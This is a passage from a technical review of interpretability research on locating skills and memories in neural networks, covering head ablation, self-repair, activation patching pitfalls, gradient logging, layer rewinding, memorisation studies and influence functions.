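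Compressed sensing, a technique for reconstructing a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are close to zero, needs only 100 or 200. In each evaluation, Bair and colleagues zeroed a random 1% to 5% of the heads and recorded the model's accuracy, for mathematics on a sample of 100 questions. They then fitted the equation

accuracy = baseline + sum of the effects of the zeroed heads + noise

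with lasso regression, which favours solutions in which most heads have no effect. The five heads with the most negative effects were the result. The method assumes that few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up. Two heads that can each do the other's job would violate the second assumption, as a and b did in the four-weight network.

The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell after the five heads were zeroed. The mathematics test is GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and the programming test is MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. The general score averages four tests of knowledge, reading and common sense.

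| Model | Heads in total | Mathematics, without the maths heads | General score, without the maths heads | Programming, without the programming heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 22.8 | 1.0 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | 40.8 | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 40.6 | 1.0 | 11.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 512 | 31.7 | 0.7 | 49.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 60.5 | 1.0 | 34.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1,920 | 23.3 | 0.2 | 36.0 |

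The effect on mathematics held up in several checks on Llama 3.1 8B. Zeroing the chosen heads lowered the score by 40.6 points, while zeroing five random heads lowered it by only 6 points on average. Mean ablation of the chosen heads had nearly as large an effect as zeroing them, lowering the score by 36.3 points. Ablating heads that Bair and colleagues had found using word problems also lowered the model's score on a separate arithmetic test by 60.2 points.

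The researchers conclude that larger models localise their skills more strongly. The Llama results broadly fit this conclusion, but the Qwen results do not. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen lost less than half as much mathematical ability as the 7-billion-parameter one, and the smallest Qwen lost the most programming ability.

The drop in the general score is small partly because Bair and colleagues removed "universal heads" from the lists before reporting results. Zeroing one of these heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered the mathematics score by 81 points, the programming score by 63 and the general score by 38. The model therefore has some heads that matter far more for mathematics than for other skills, and others that matter for almost every skill.

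Two of the five maths heads account for most of the damage in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier work found that one of them attends mainly to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. If they do the same here, they seem more likely to route the numbers to where the model calculates than to do the calculation themselves. In preliminary experiments, Bair and colleagues found that a model did poorly when they kept the task's heads and disabled most of the others, so they describe the heads as necessary but not sufficient.

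The choice of test can also mislead. In the two smaller Llama models, zeroing a single head reduced accuracy on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to roughly the level of guessing. But it had the same effect on accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with the same multiple-choice format. A researcher who had used only the questions on hazardous topics might have concluded that the head stored dangerous knowledge.

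Removing heads can also improve a skill. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, removed each head of three small models individually, picked the ten whose removal helped most, and tried combinations of up to three. The best combination raised the arithmetic accuracy of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, from 70.4% to 83.5% on questions not used in the search. All twelve pairings of model and task improved, most by less than 3 points. They also proved, for a simplified attention model, that training on two conflicting tasks can concentrate in one head a feature that helps one task and harms the other, but they do not claim that this explains the gains in real models.

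### Whether single facts are harder to locate

In *Capability Localization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that capabilities have a location in a model's neurons but individual facts do not. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of 1,000 facts four ways, then applied three existing methods to GPT-J, an older open model. One method looks for neurons, one uses causal tracing to look for layers, and one looks for circuits. If a method finds where a fact is stored, rewording the prompt should not change the location much. But the locations for different wordings overlapped by 37.3% at most. The paper's introduction and results give conflicting figures for the individual methods, so only the general finding of low overlap is safe to use.

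Huang and colleagues also compared the neurons that one method selected with random neurons. Doubling the neurons' activations made the right answer more likely in 85.1% of cases for the selected neurons and 72.3% for random ones. Zeroing the activations made the right answer less likely in 72.4% of cases for the selected neurons and 82.6% for random ones, so by this test the selected neurons were no more necessary than random ones. To locate capabilities, they pooled many examples of the same type, and they report that the neurons they found overlapped by 96.42% on GSM8K.

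This is good evidence against three methods of locating facts in one model, but weaker evidence that facts have no location, since a better method might find one. The comparison with capabilities is also uneven, because pooling many examples averages out the quirks of individual prompts, which makes any ranking more stable.

An unstable list of heads can still include causally important ones. When Bair and colleagues used 100 evaluations, on average only a third of their top five maths heads were also in the top five found by testing heads one at a time. Zeroing the heads on the unstable list still lowered the model's score by about 40 points, because the lists tended to share the one or two heads that mattered most.

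### Small changes to the weights

Ablation replaces everything that a component outputs. The *refined local learning coefficient*, from Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, instead measures how the loss responds to small, typical changes in a component's weights. Wang and colleagues hold the rest of the network fixed and randomly sample weights for one attention head close to their trained values, favouring samples with low loss. The estimate is

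λ ≈ nβ × (average loss over the sampled weights − loss at the trained weights)

where n is the number of data samples and β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss.

In theory, λ describes how quickly the set of acceptable weights shrinks as the permitted rise in loss gets smaller. Halving the permitted rise shrinks the volume of that set by a factor of 2^λ. For one weight v with loss ½hv², the permitted range is proportional to the square root of the permitted rise, so λ = ½ for any positive curvature h. A weight that does not affect the loss adds nothing to λ. The Fisher information grows with the curvature, but λ is closer to a count of the directions in weight space that have to be set precisely.

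Wang and colleagues applied this to transformers with two layers of attention and no MLPs. In the second layer, heads with high coefficients had memorised many common sequences of tokens. Heads with low coefficients followed simple rules, such as matching brackets or "induction" (finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting what came after it). The coefficient therefore measures the complexity of what a head has learned, while ablation measures how much worse the model performs without the head. An induction head can be simple and still very important to the model, so a low coefficient is no reason to think that the model could do without the head.

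The two methods can still support each other. Two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on general text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. When Wang and colleagues ablated that head, the predictions that worsened most tended to involve punctuation and special characters, which fits with the head specialising in code.

The coefficient's theory assumes that the network is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely during training. Wang and colleagues trust the order of their estimates more than the values. They calculated the coefficient for each head at many checkpoints and found that the heads started with similar values and then diverged, while heads of the same type followed similar curves. Each point on a curve measures the network's sensitivity at that checkpoint. The curve shows when a head became more complex, but not which weight changes produced a particular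 skill.

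## Why disruption can miss or misplace a capability

A researcher can run an ablation correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about where a capability is. The conclusion depends on how the rest of the network responds, how the substitute value affects the network, and which inputs the test includes. Each can mislead in known ways, and most of these problems have at least a partial remedy.

### Backups and self-repair

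In an early example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small picks the right name and found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. At the end of the circuit, "name mover" heads attend to the right name and copy it to the output. When the researchers knocked out these heads, other heads that do not normally move the name to the output took over the copying.

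These backup heads are idle until something else fails, whereas weights a and b in the four-weight network were both always active. Ablating a backup head alone therefore has almost no effect, and ablating the name movers alone understates how much the intact network relies on them.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured the size of such compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. It compared each layer's *direct effect* with its *total effect*. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's chosen answer, with every other layer held as it was. The total effect is the change in that score when the layer is ablated and later layers are free to respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger, since losing a layer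 should also disturb the layers that use its output.

After attention layer 18 was ablated, for instance, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Some late MLP layers, which usually lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model compensated this way even though DeepMind had trained it without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. An earlier guess was that networks learn to compensate from dropout.

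Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single heads on ordinary text, and part of what they found is not a backup at all. Before a transformer converts the residual stream into scores, it divides the stream by a number S proportional to the stream's overall size. Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains counts for more:

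change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the right token has a score of 10, of which one head supplies 0.5, and ablating the head makes S/S′ = 1.02. The score then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, instead of −0.5. The ablation thus hides more than a third of the head's contribution, although no other component has taken over its function. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they advise treating this figure as rough.

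Much of the rest comes from neurons that were cancelling part of the head's output. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the score falls by only 0.3. In Llama 7B, a single neuron made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons responsible change from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was strongest. A researcher therefore can't list the repairing neurons once and disable the same ones in every later test.

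Rushing and Nanda point out that repair is usually incomplete and that a few components matter far more than the rest, so a search for the important ones will mostly still find them. Ranking components by importance is less reliable, because two heads with equal contributions can get very different scores if the network compensates for the loss of one better than the other. On individual tokens, repair sometimes exceeds the original contribution, and the ablated model does better than the intact one.

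### Testing in both directions

When redundant parts are active at the same time, the two-way testing that Mueller recommends takes less computation than ablating every possible combination. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, treat circuits as combinations of three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER sums them. The table shows what happens when a gate's two inputs are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run.

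| Gate | Clean run | Clean run, one input corrupted | Corrupted run | Corrupted run, one input restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Corrupting a gate's inputs one at a time reveals AND and ADDER gates but misses OR gates, while restoring them one at a time reveals OR and ADDER gates but misses AND gates. Most circuit searches only corrupt inputs. Chen and colleagues propose running both searches and comparing the results. A connection that both searches find belongs to an ADDER gate, one that only corruption finds belongs to an AND gate, and one that only restoration finds belongs to an OR gate. The two searches have to be equally strict, or some ADDER connections will appear in only one search and be misclassified as AND or OR connections. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined backup routes for the same function,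 while AND gates often joined different functions that the task required.

A search that permanently removes connections as it runs, such as ACDC, finds only one of the two inputs to an OR gate. Once it removes one input, the other becomes necessary and stays in the circuit. The resulting circuit can reproduce the behaviour by itself, but deleting it from the full network leaves the behaviour intact because the full network still contains the other input.

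The function min(1, a + b) in the four-weight network behaves as an OR gate, so restoring the signals from a and b one at a time in a corrupted run would identify both without an earlier checkpoint. The same method should reveal little about a backup name mover unless the researcher first disables the main heads. The backup's output in a clean run contains hardly any of the name signal, so copying that output into another run restores hardly anything.

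### Values the network never meets

The substitute value can do damage of its own. Li and Janson found that it accounts for most of the harm from the older ablation methods on the name task. It can also have the opposite effect. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in Pythia-160M that is followed only by the final rescaling. Setting the head's output to zero sometimes raised the right token's score, even though the head had been pushing that score up, because the rescaling then divided by a much smaller number. They suggest avoiding zero ablation, or holding the rescaling factor at its original value during the test.

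Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average. No other method that chooses its substitute without using the current input can do less average damage. Such a method uses either a constant or a random draw from a set of values, and the average damage over the draws can't be lower than the damage from the best single value. The optimal constant removes just as much information about the input, so any extra damage from another such method must come from its substitute value.

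Optimal ablation makes the score cleaner, but it also changes what the score means. It measures only the part of a component's contribution that varies across the test inputs, and some capabilities may depend on a part that doesn't vary. Suppose a fine-tuned model answers in capitals because one component adds the same "use capitals" signal on every test prompt. Optimal ablation replaces the component's output with the best constant, which is that same signal, so the behaviour doesn't change and the component scores zero. Zero ablation would have found the component because it removes the signal.

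Mean ablation can leave in place the information it is meant to remove, as Wang and colleagues found. Every sentence in their name task repeats one of the names, so a head's average output over those sentences still carries the information that a name is repeated. They instead averaged over similar sentences with three different names, which removed the information but required knowing in advance which constant features of the prompts mattered.

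### Parts that everything passes through

A component can also score highly because the whole network needs it. The weight r was one example, and the "universal heads" that Bair and colleagues had to remove from their lists were another. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still performed well on the name task after they knocked out any single MLP layer except the first. In Chinchilla, ablating early layers had large total effects on factual recall, but those layers had almost no direct effect on the answer. Neither result shows that an early layer does anything specific to names or facts, because every later layer reads from a stream that the early layers helped write.

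The obvious way to check whether a component is specific to a task is to test the ablated model on unrelated tasks. Another is to rank components by their direct effect on the output, but this leaves out effects that pass through other components. The name task, for example, depends on "S-inhibition" heads, which steer the name mover heads away from the name that occurs twice. They do this by changing where the name movers attend, so a ranking by direct effect could overlook them even though their role in the task is quite specific.

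*Path patching* is more selective because it replaces a head's output only along chosen routes, such as the route to the part of the name movers that determines where they attend. Wang and colleagues found four S-inhibition heads this way, working backwards from the output one step at a time. The researcher must still know which routes are worth testing.

Ablating the MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time also settled little. The model could still do the task when the researchers ablated any single layer after the first, but not when they ablated them all together. The later MLPs may share some of the work of choosing a name, or perhaps no model would function with so much of it missing. The joint ablation can't distinguish these explanations.

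### Directions that open an unused pathway

In some patching experiments, the researcher changes an activation only along a chosen direction, which is a fixed combination of neurons, to match the other run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the answer through a route that the network does not normally use.

For example, suppose a network computes three hidden values from its input x, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and outputs y = 2h₂ + h₃. On every ordinary input, y = x, and the signal travels entirely through h₃. h₁ does not affect the output. Changing h₂ would affect it, but h₂ is always 0. The table shows the results of patching values from a run with x = −1 into a run with x = 1.

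| Patched part | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₁ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| The direction h₁ + h₂ | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The sum h₁ + h₂ is 1 in this run and −1 in the other. To make the sum −1, the patch subtracts 1 from each value. That moves h₂ to a value it never takes in normal use, and the output flips exactly as it would if the researcher had patched h₃. A researcher who looked only at the effect on the output would find this direction as good a location as the true one.

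Makelov, Lange and Nanda reported cases of this kind in the name task and in factual recall. One check is to remove from the direction the component that has no effect on later layers, then patch again. In the example, this removes h₁ and leaves h₂, and the patch stops working.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this standard is too strict, because it would also count some intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They also argued that the cases in real models came from how Makelov, Lange and Nanda had trained and evaluated their directions. The dispute is about how often the problem occurs and what should be called an illusion. The arithmetic holds either way, which is a reason to be more careful with a direction that an optimiser found by searching for a large effect than with a whole head or layer.

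### Parts whose removal helps

Many rankings of a model's parts assume that removing a relevant part makes the model worse. Two "negative name mover" heads in the circuit for the name task are exceptions. They lower the score of the name they attend to, and patching them raised the margin by which the model favoured the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which would limit the loss when it is wrong.

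The October 2026 theorem by Nguyen and colleagues shows how successful training can produce a head that a task would be better off without. Their simplified model has three attention heads and learns two tasks that share an input U, which is +1 or −1 at random. Task A has a second input V, and the right answer is bV, so the model should ignore U. Task B has a second input W, and the right answer is aU + cW. The model cannot distinguish the two tasks, so it must give U the same coefficient in both. The best coefficient is 0 for task A and a for task B, and training settles on a/2.

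With a = 2, the coefficient is 1 and each task has a squared error of 1. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, from small random starting weights, gradient descent concentrates each of the three inputs in one head, chosen independently and with equal probability. The head that gets U carries neither V nor W with probability (2/3)² = 4/9. If it carries neither, removing it lowers task A's error from 1 to 0 and raises task B's from 1 to 4. A researcher who tested only task A would wrongly conclude that the head was a defect, because it is half of the best available compromise between the two tasks.

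The practical lesson is modest: report the sign of each effect, and test the other tasks before calling a part useless.

Other harmful parts are side effects of limited space. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Anthropic, 2026) examines the *virtual weights* of a one-layer transformer. Each virtual weight is the direct influence of one token or feature on another, calculated by multiplying together the matrices between them. The model has about 2.9 million ordinary weights but some 331 million virtual ones. These influences all pass through a residual stream only 256 numbers wide, so the model can't set each virtual weight independently.

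In capitalised text, for example, the token "IN" might continue as "INE", as at the end of ACETYLCHOLINE. Yet the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make predictions worse, but it does little damage because other paths outweigh it.

Turner and colleagues therefore score each weight on two measures. *Effectiveness* is how much the weight changes the output probabilities, and *helpfulness* is how much the loss rises without it. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (a unit of prediction error), whereas choosing which weights to remove by their size worked far worse. The most effective weights were helpful, but those in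 the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful, so measuring effectiveness can't replace measuring helpfulness.

### Skills the test leaves idle

Disruption can lower a score only if it starts above its minimum. If a model can write in capitals on request but no test prompt includes that request, the score is zero before and after the ablation, whichever component the researcher removes. A model that never learned the skill would give the same result.

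A component can be idle in this way even when the model as a whole is using the skill. Rushing and Nanda report that some backup name movers do move names on more general text, although other heads do this on the prompts of the name task. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the same residual stream that the name movers read, the backup heads began to move names. On this evidence, "backup" describes what the heads do on one set of prompts but is a poor description of what they have learned.

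Wider test sets help, but averaging over them can hide a skill that matters only occasionally. Rushing and Nanda therefore measured each head's repair on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Another option is to calculate what a head would do if it were active. Wang and colleagues passed the internal representation of a name through each head's output weights, as though the head attended only to that name. For the name movers, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They used this to confirm the role of heads they had already found, but the calculation doesn't require the head to be active on the test prompts.

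### When the most disturbed layer is the wrong one to restore

Two reasonable measures of where a failure occurs can give opposite results. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, August 2026) studied models that solve school mathematics problems but fail when the text contains typos or similar errors. It scored every layer in two ways.

What they call *sensitivity* is the distance between a layer's hidden state on the clean text and on the corrupted text:

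divergence = 1 − cosine similarity of the two average hidden states

They measured what they call *causality* with activation patching, putting one layer's clean hidden state into the corrupted run and counting how many of the failed problems the model then solved. The names can be confusing because a sensitivity-based method usually changes a component and measures the behaviour, as patching does, whereas divergence changes the input and measures the component.

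The next table gives the rank correlation between the two measures across layers and the share of failures the model recovered from when the researchers restored every layer at once. The second figure is a check on whether patching works on that model at all.

| Model | Recovery with all layers restored | Correlation of divergence and patching |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 100% | −0.88 |
| Llama-3 8B | 90% | −0.72 |
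| Mistral 7B | at most 65% | −0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67% | +0.03 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 60% | +0.39 |

Labiosa and colleagues count only models with at least 80% recovery as confirmed, which leaves Phi-3.5 and Llama-3. The rule is sensible, but it excludes both models that lack the negative correlation. Neighbouring layers behave so similarly that each correlation is based on the equivalent of about three to five independent data points, so the reported p-values below 0.001 deserve little weight. The patching results come from 50 problems for Phi-3.5 and 100 for Llama-3.

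The Llama-3 result makes sense if the damage enters early and then spreads. Divergence grows with depth, but patching works best at layer 1, where correcting a small difference prevents larger ones later. The Phi-3.5 result is harder to explain. Its divergence is large in the early layers and then partly fades, and patching also works best early, in layers 1 to 8, so one would expect a positive correlation rather than −0.88.

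The researchers also tried to repair each model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, in one group of neighbouring layers at a time. In Llama-3, an adapter in layers 5 to 9 lowered accuracy on corrupted problems by 6.4 percentage points, while one in the deepest group raised it by 1.1. In Qwen2.5 7B, an adapter in the worst group lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, and one in the deepest group raised it by 0.3.

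Patching can succeed where an adapter fails because it supplies the exact clean state for one problem. An adapter applies a learned correction to every input, including clean ones, and later layers receive the altered result. Labiosa and colleagues found that the earliest adapters disturbed the processing of clean text the most. But their claim that patching identifies the most damaging places for an adapter is too strong, because in Phi-3.5, adapters in layers 0 to 4 and 5 to 9 caused losses of only 1.4 and 0.9 points, while those in layers 10 to 14 caused the largest loss, 5.3 points. It is safer to conclude that an adapter may work poorly in layers where patching works well.

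### What the finished weights cannot date

Better substitutes, broader prompts and tests in both directions can reduce the errors described so far, but they can't show when the network learned a part. As with the three routes to f = ab, two training runs that end with identical weights give identical results on every disruption test, even if the network learned the part in the first week of one run and the last week of the other.

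In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and OLMo, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous one had added. The cosine similarity between their contributions averaged about −0.2, where 0 would mean unrelated directions and −1 exact opposites.

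The researchers then doubled one layer's contribution to the next layer's input in the finished network, and the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution instead, the next layer often began to write in the same direction, partly making up for the loss. This looks like self-repair, though Patrawala and colleagues caution that a separate mechanism may be responsible. Correction between neighbouring layers can't explain every case of self-repair, because they found no systematic correction of this kind in GPT-2, the family in which Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads.

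These interventions show that a layer responds to the one before it, but not when training produced the response. To find out, Patrawala and colleagues examined saved checkpoints of OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish them. OLMo 7B showed no consistent correction 5% of the way through training. By 21%, after about half a trillion tokens, a consistent correction had appeared in the middle layers, and it then strengthened and spread. Pretraining therefore produced the correction before any fine-tuning. If the developers saved checkpoints, a researcher can also repeat an ablation at each one to learn when a network came to depend on a part.

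## Reading the record of training: gradients, checkpoints and examples

To learn what training did to a part of a network, a researcher needs a record of the training itself, because even an ablation repeated at every checkpoint does not show this. A log of gradients shows how strongly each training example pushed each weight, and in which direction. Checkpoints show the net result of those pushes between two points in training, and they let a researcher put an old version of a component back into the finished network. Both kinds of record can point to specific parts of the network. Influence estimates instead indicate which examples in the training data did most to shape a behaviour.

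### Logging every gradient

A complete log is simple in principle but very large. *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability*, a write-up from the SERI MATS research programme, describes training a three-layer language model on Wikipedia text and saving every example's contribution to every update. The log took up 882 gigabytes, even though the model had only 12.2 million weights and the log left out the embeddings (the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back), which held about nine-tenths of those weights.

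The researchers first logged a single update for each batch of 20 examples and could find no relationship between an update and the text that produced it. They solved this by splitting each update into 20 shares, one per example. They then kept only the largest shifts at each step and looked for words that were unusually common in the text that caused them.

One neuron in the last layer changed sharply whenever the text contained the word "war". To check the finding, the researchers zeroed the neuron in the finished model. The prediction changed in 56% of the cases where either the intact or the ablated model predicted "war". In the examples they print, the intact model predicted another word and the ablated model predicted "war", so the neuron seems to have suppressed the word where it did not belong. Its activations on "war" were unremarkable, so the researchers could not have identified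 it from activations alone.

The log was much less useful for early layers. Zeroing one early neuron changed the model's predictions for 330 words, but the log had flagged only eight of them. An early neuron affects the output through all the layers above it, which may be why the training text that changed the neuron had so little to do with the words it affected.

### Where an image classifier keeps wrong labels

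In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) used several methods to investigate where networks memorise individual examples. They trained image classifiers after changing 10% of the training labels to a random wrong class. A network can learn to label a particular picture of a frog as a truck only by memorising it, so its accuracy at reproducing the wrong labels measures memorisation. Earlier studies had concluded that memorisation happens in the last few layers.

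Their first method, *gradient accounting*, compares the gradients that different groups of examples produce in each layer. At each epoch (one pass through the training data), Maini and colleagues computed one gradient for the clean examples and another for the mislabelled ones, and measured the length of each. The mislabelled examples were only a tenth of the data, but their gradient was about as long as the clean one, so each mislabelled example contributed roughly ten times as much as a clean example. This was true in every layer, and no layer stood out as the place where memorisation happened.

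The two gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions. For most of the time the network was learning the wrong labels, their cosine similarity was below −0.75 in every layer. If two gradients of length 1 have a cosine similarity of −0.75, their sum has length √(1 + 1 − 1.5), or about 0.71; at −0.95, the length is about 0.32. A researcher who had only the weight differences between checkpoints would see what remained after this cancellation, and could mistake a layer with two strong, opposing gradients for one that training had barely affected.

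Like the size of a weight's change, a gradient's length does not show whether the push helped the network recall the labels.

Their second method, *layer rewinding*, comes closer to testing this. Maini and colleagues replaced one layer's weights in the finished network with that layer's weights from an earlier epoch, then measured accuracy again. Rewinding combines the two families of methods, since it disrupts one part of a finished network, as ablation does, but takes the replacement weights from the network's own history. It therefore tests whether the network needs the changes training made to a layer after that epoch, rather than whether it needs the layer at all.

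The table gives y for the four-weight network after a researcher returns weights to their values before fine-tuning. It first lists the original network, which caps a + b at 1, and then the version that averages a and b.

| Rewound weights | y with the cap | y with the average |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1 | 1 |
| a | 1 | 0.5 |
| b | 1 | 0.5 |
| d | 1 | 1 |
| a and b together | 0 | 0 |

Rewinding no longer singles out r, and it does not flag d. With the average, it identifies only a and b, but with the cap, rewinding one weight at a time misses both, as ablation did.

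In the image classifiers, accuracy on the mislabelled examples stayed below 20% until epoch 30 of 50. Yet rewinding one of the final layers to its weights from before epoch 30 hardly reduced the finished network's accuracy on those examples. The layers that did matter were at different depths in different architectures, and were mostly the same ones that mattered for clean examples. The result is also harder to interpret because layers learn at different speeds. If a layer stops changing by epoch 10, rewinding it to epoch 15 has no effect, whatever the layer stores.

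To remove this complication, Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its random starting values, froze the others, and retrained the reset layer on clean examples only. For most layers, including the last few, accuracy on the mislabelled examples returned to nearly 100%. The frozen layers must have held enough information to produce the wrong labels, so the retrained layer was dispensable.

If accuracy on the mislabelled examples stays low after retraining, the layer may have stored the memory, or retraining may have found a solution that suits the clean data but does not work with the other layers. In one layer of a network for handwritten digits, accuracy on the mislabelled examples passed 70% during retraining and then ended below 10%. The low final figure can't show that the layer had stored the labels, since the same layer had come close to passing the test a few epochs earlier. Even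 if every layer is dispensable individually, the memory may still be in the layers, because two of them might each hold a copy.

Finally, Maini and colleagues searched the finished network for neurons to remove, one example at a time. They used gradients to choose the neuron whose removal would most raise the loss on that example while keeping the average loss on other training data low. They zeroed it and repeated the search until the prediction changed. In convolutional layers, which apply the same pattern detectors across the whole image, they removed one detector at a time. Changing the prediction took an average of 5.1 removals for a mislabelled example and 15.7 for a clean one. The chosen neurons were scattered over many layers.

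Maini and colleagues conclude that a small number of neurons, spread across the network, do the memorising. The evidence that memorisation isn't confined to any one layer is strong, because gradients, rewinding, retraining and the neuron search all support it. The evidence for a small number of neurons is weaker because it comes from ablation alone. A network could store a wrong label across hundreds of neurons, but so weakly that removing any five would change the prediction. Removing the neurons for a mislabelled example hurt performance on the rest of the training data less than removing those for a clean one, but it also removed only a third as many neurons.

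### Memorisation in language models

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, asked the same question about text. They fine-tuned four small language models, each with 12 layers, on 12 classification tasks such as judging the sentiment of a film review, after changing 15% of the labels. They used four methods:

- retraining layers on clean examples;
- swapping in layers from a twin model that they had fine-tuned on the correct labels;
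- measuring the gradient of the loss on mislabelled examples in each layer;
- training probes to tell mislabelled examples from clean ones.

Dankers and Titov first tried these methods on models in which only two known layers could learn the wrong labels. Swapping and retraining almost always ranked one of those two layers first. Gradients and probes did so just over 60% of the time, and for the Pythia model, gradients did barely better than guessing. Dankers and Titov point out that the test favored swapping and retraining because it confined the memory to whole layers, which are what both methods change.

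When Dankers and Titov let all the layers learn and then swapped or retrained one layer, most models still gave the memorised wrong label for more than 85% of the mislabelled examples, so no single layer was decisive. In two tasks they examined closely, they had to change 7 to 10 of the 12 layers to remove the memorisation completely. This also rules out the possibility that two layers each held a copy, since changing that pair would then have been enough.

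Early layers mattered more for memorisation than late ones on average, contrary to the older view from image classification. Dankers and Titov found that a model's internal representation of a mislabelled example moves gradually from its true class to the wrong one, starting in the first layers. Early interventions work better because they act before the representation has moved far, but this does not mean that training stored most of the memory in the early layers. Later layers contributed more to memorisation on tasks where the model generalised better to new examples.

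Random wrong labels are an artificial kind of memory. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, instead studied passages that Pythia models had learned to repeat word for word. They built on the path integral to split the effect of each update on a passage into three factors:

change in loss = −(sensitivity × size of update × alignment)

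Sensitivity is the length of the passage's gradient, averaged along the step. Alignment is the cosine between that gradient and the update, signed so that positive alignment lowers the loss. Eichin and colleagues calculated these factors separately for each layer and each source of updates: the passage itself, other text, and weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights.

In the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B, memorised passages that occurred more than five times in the training data had an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 with their own updates. The alignment was about 0.25 for rarer memorised passages and about 0.18 for passages the model did not memorise. Updates from other text tended to erase the frequent passages, especially in the lowest layers, but had little effect on the rare ones. On this account, frequent passages need repetition because the rest of training keeps erasing them.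 A researcher could not learn this from the finished model, because it does not record how often training had to restore a memory.

Pythia's developers published checkpoints and training data, but not the optimiser's internal state. Eichin and colleagues therefore left out momentum and estimated the optimiser's running average of squared gradients when they simulated one update at each checkpoint with the passages added to the batch. They acknowledge that these approximations could bias the results.

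The input embeddings had the largest updates, and embedding weights made up most of a ranking of weights by their influence on memorisation. But when Eichin and colleagues zeroed the top-ranked weights, the model lost its ability to predict ordinary text as well as its memory of the passages. They concluded that the large embedding updates were "an artifact of training". Like d in the four-weight network, the embeddings had changed a lot for other reasons.

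With the embeddings excluded, zeroing far fewer than one in a thousand weights removed nearly all the memorised passages from Pythia-1B and raised the loss on other text only slightly. Influence scores from the first 2,000 training steps were enough to find suitable weights.

Eichin and colleagues take this to confirm that they located the memories, but their other results make that doubtful. Alignment was highest in the MLPs, while most of the weights they removed were in attention layers. In models of up to a billion parameters, disabling a single attention head was enough. One head is unlikely to store dozens of unrelated passages. It more probably routes information needed to recall all of them, and Eichin and colleagues suggest that early training builds a shared mechanism in a first-layer head.

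### Tracing a head back to its examples

A gradient log shows what each example did at one step. An *influence function* estimates what would have happened by the end if an example had counted for slightly more. The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the average loss, at weights θ. Giving example z a small extra weight ε moves the minimum by approximately

Δθ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

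where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z and H is the matrix of curvatures of the average loss. Multiplying this movement by the gradient of a score f gives the effect on that score. For each unit of ε,

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

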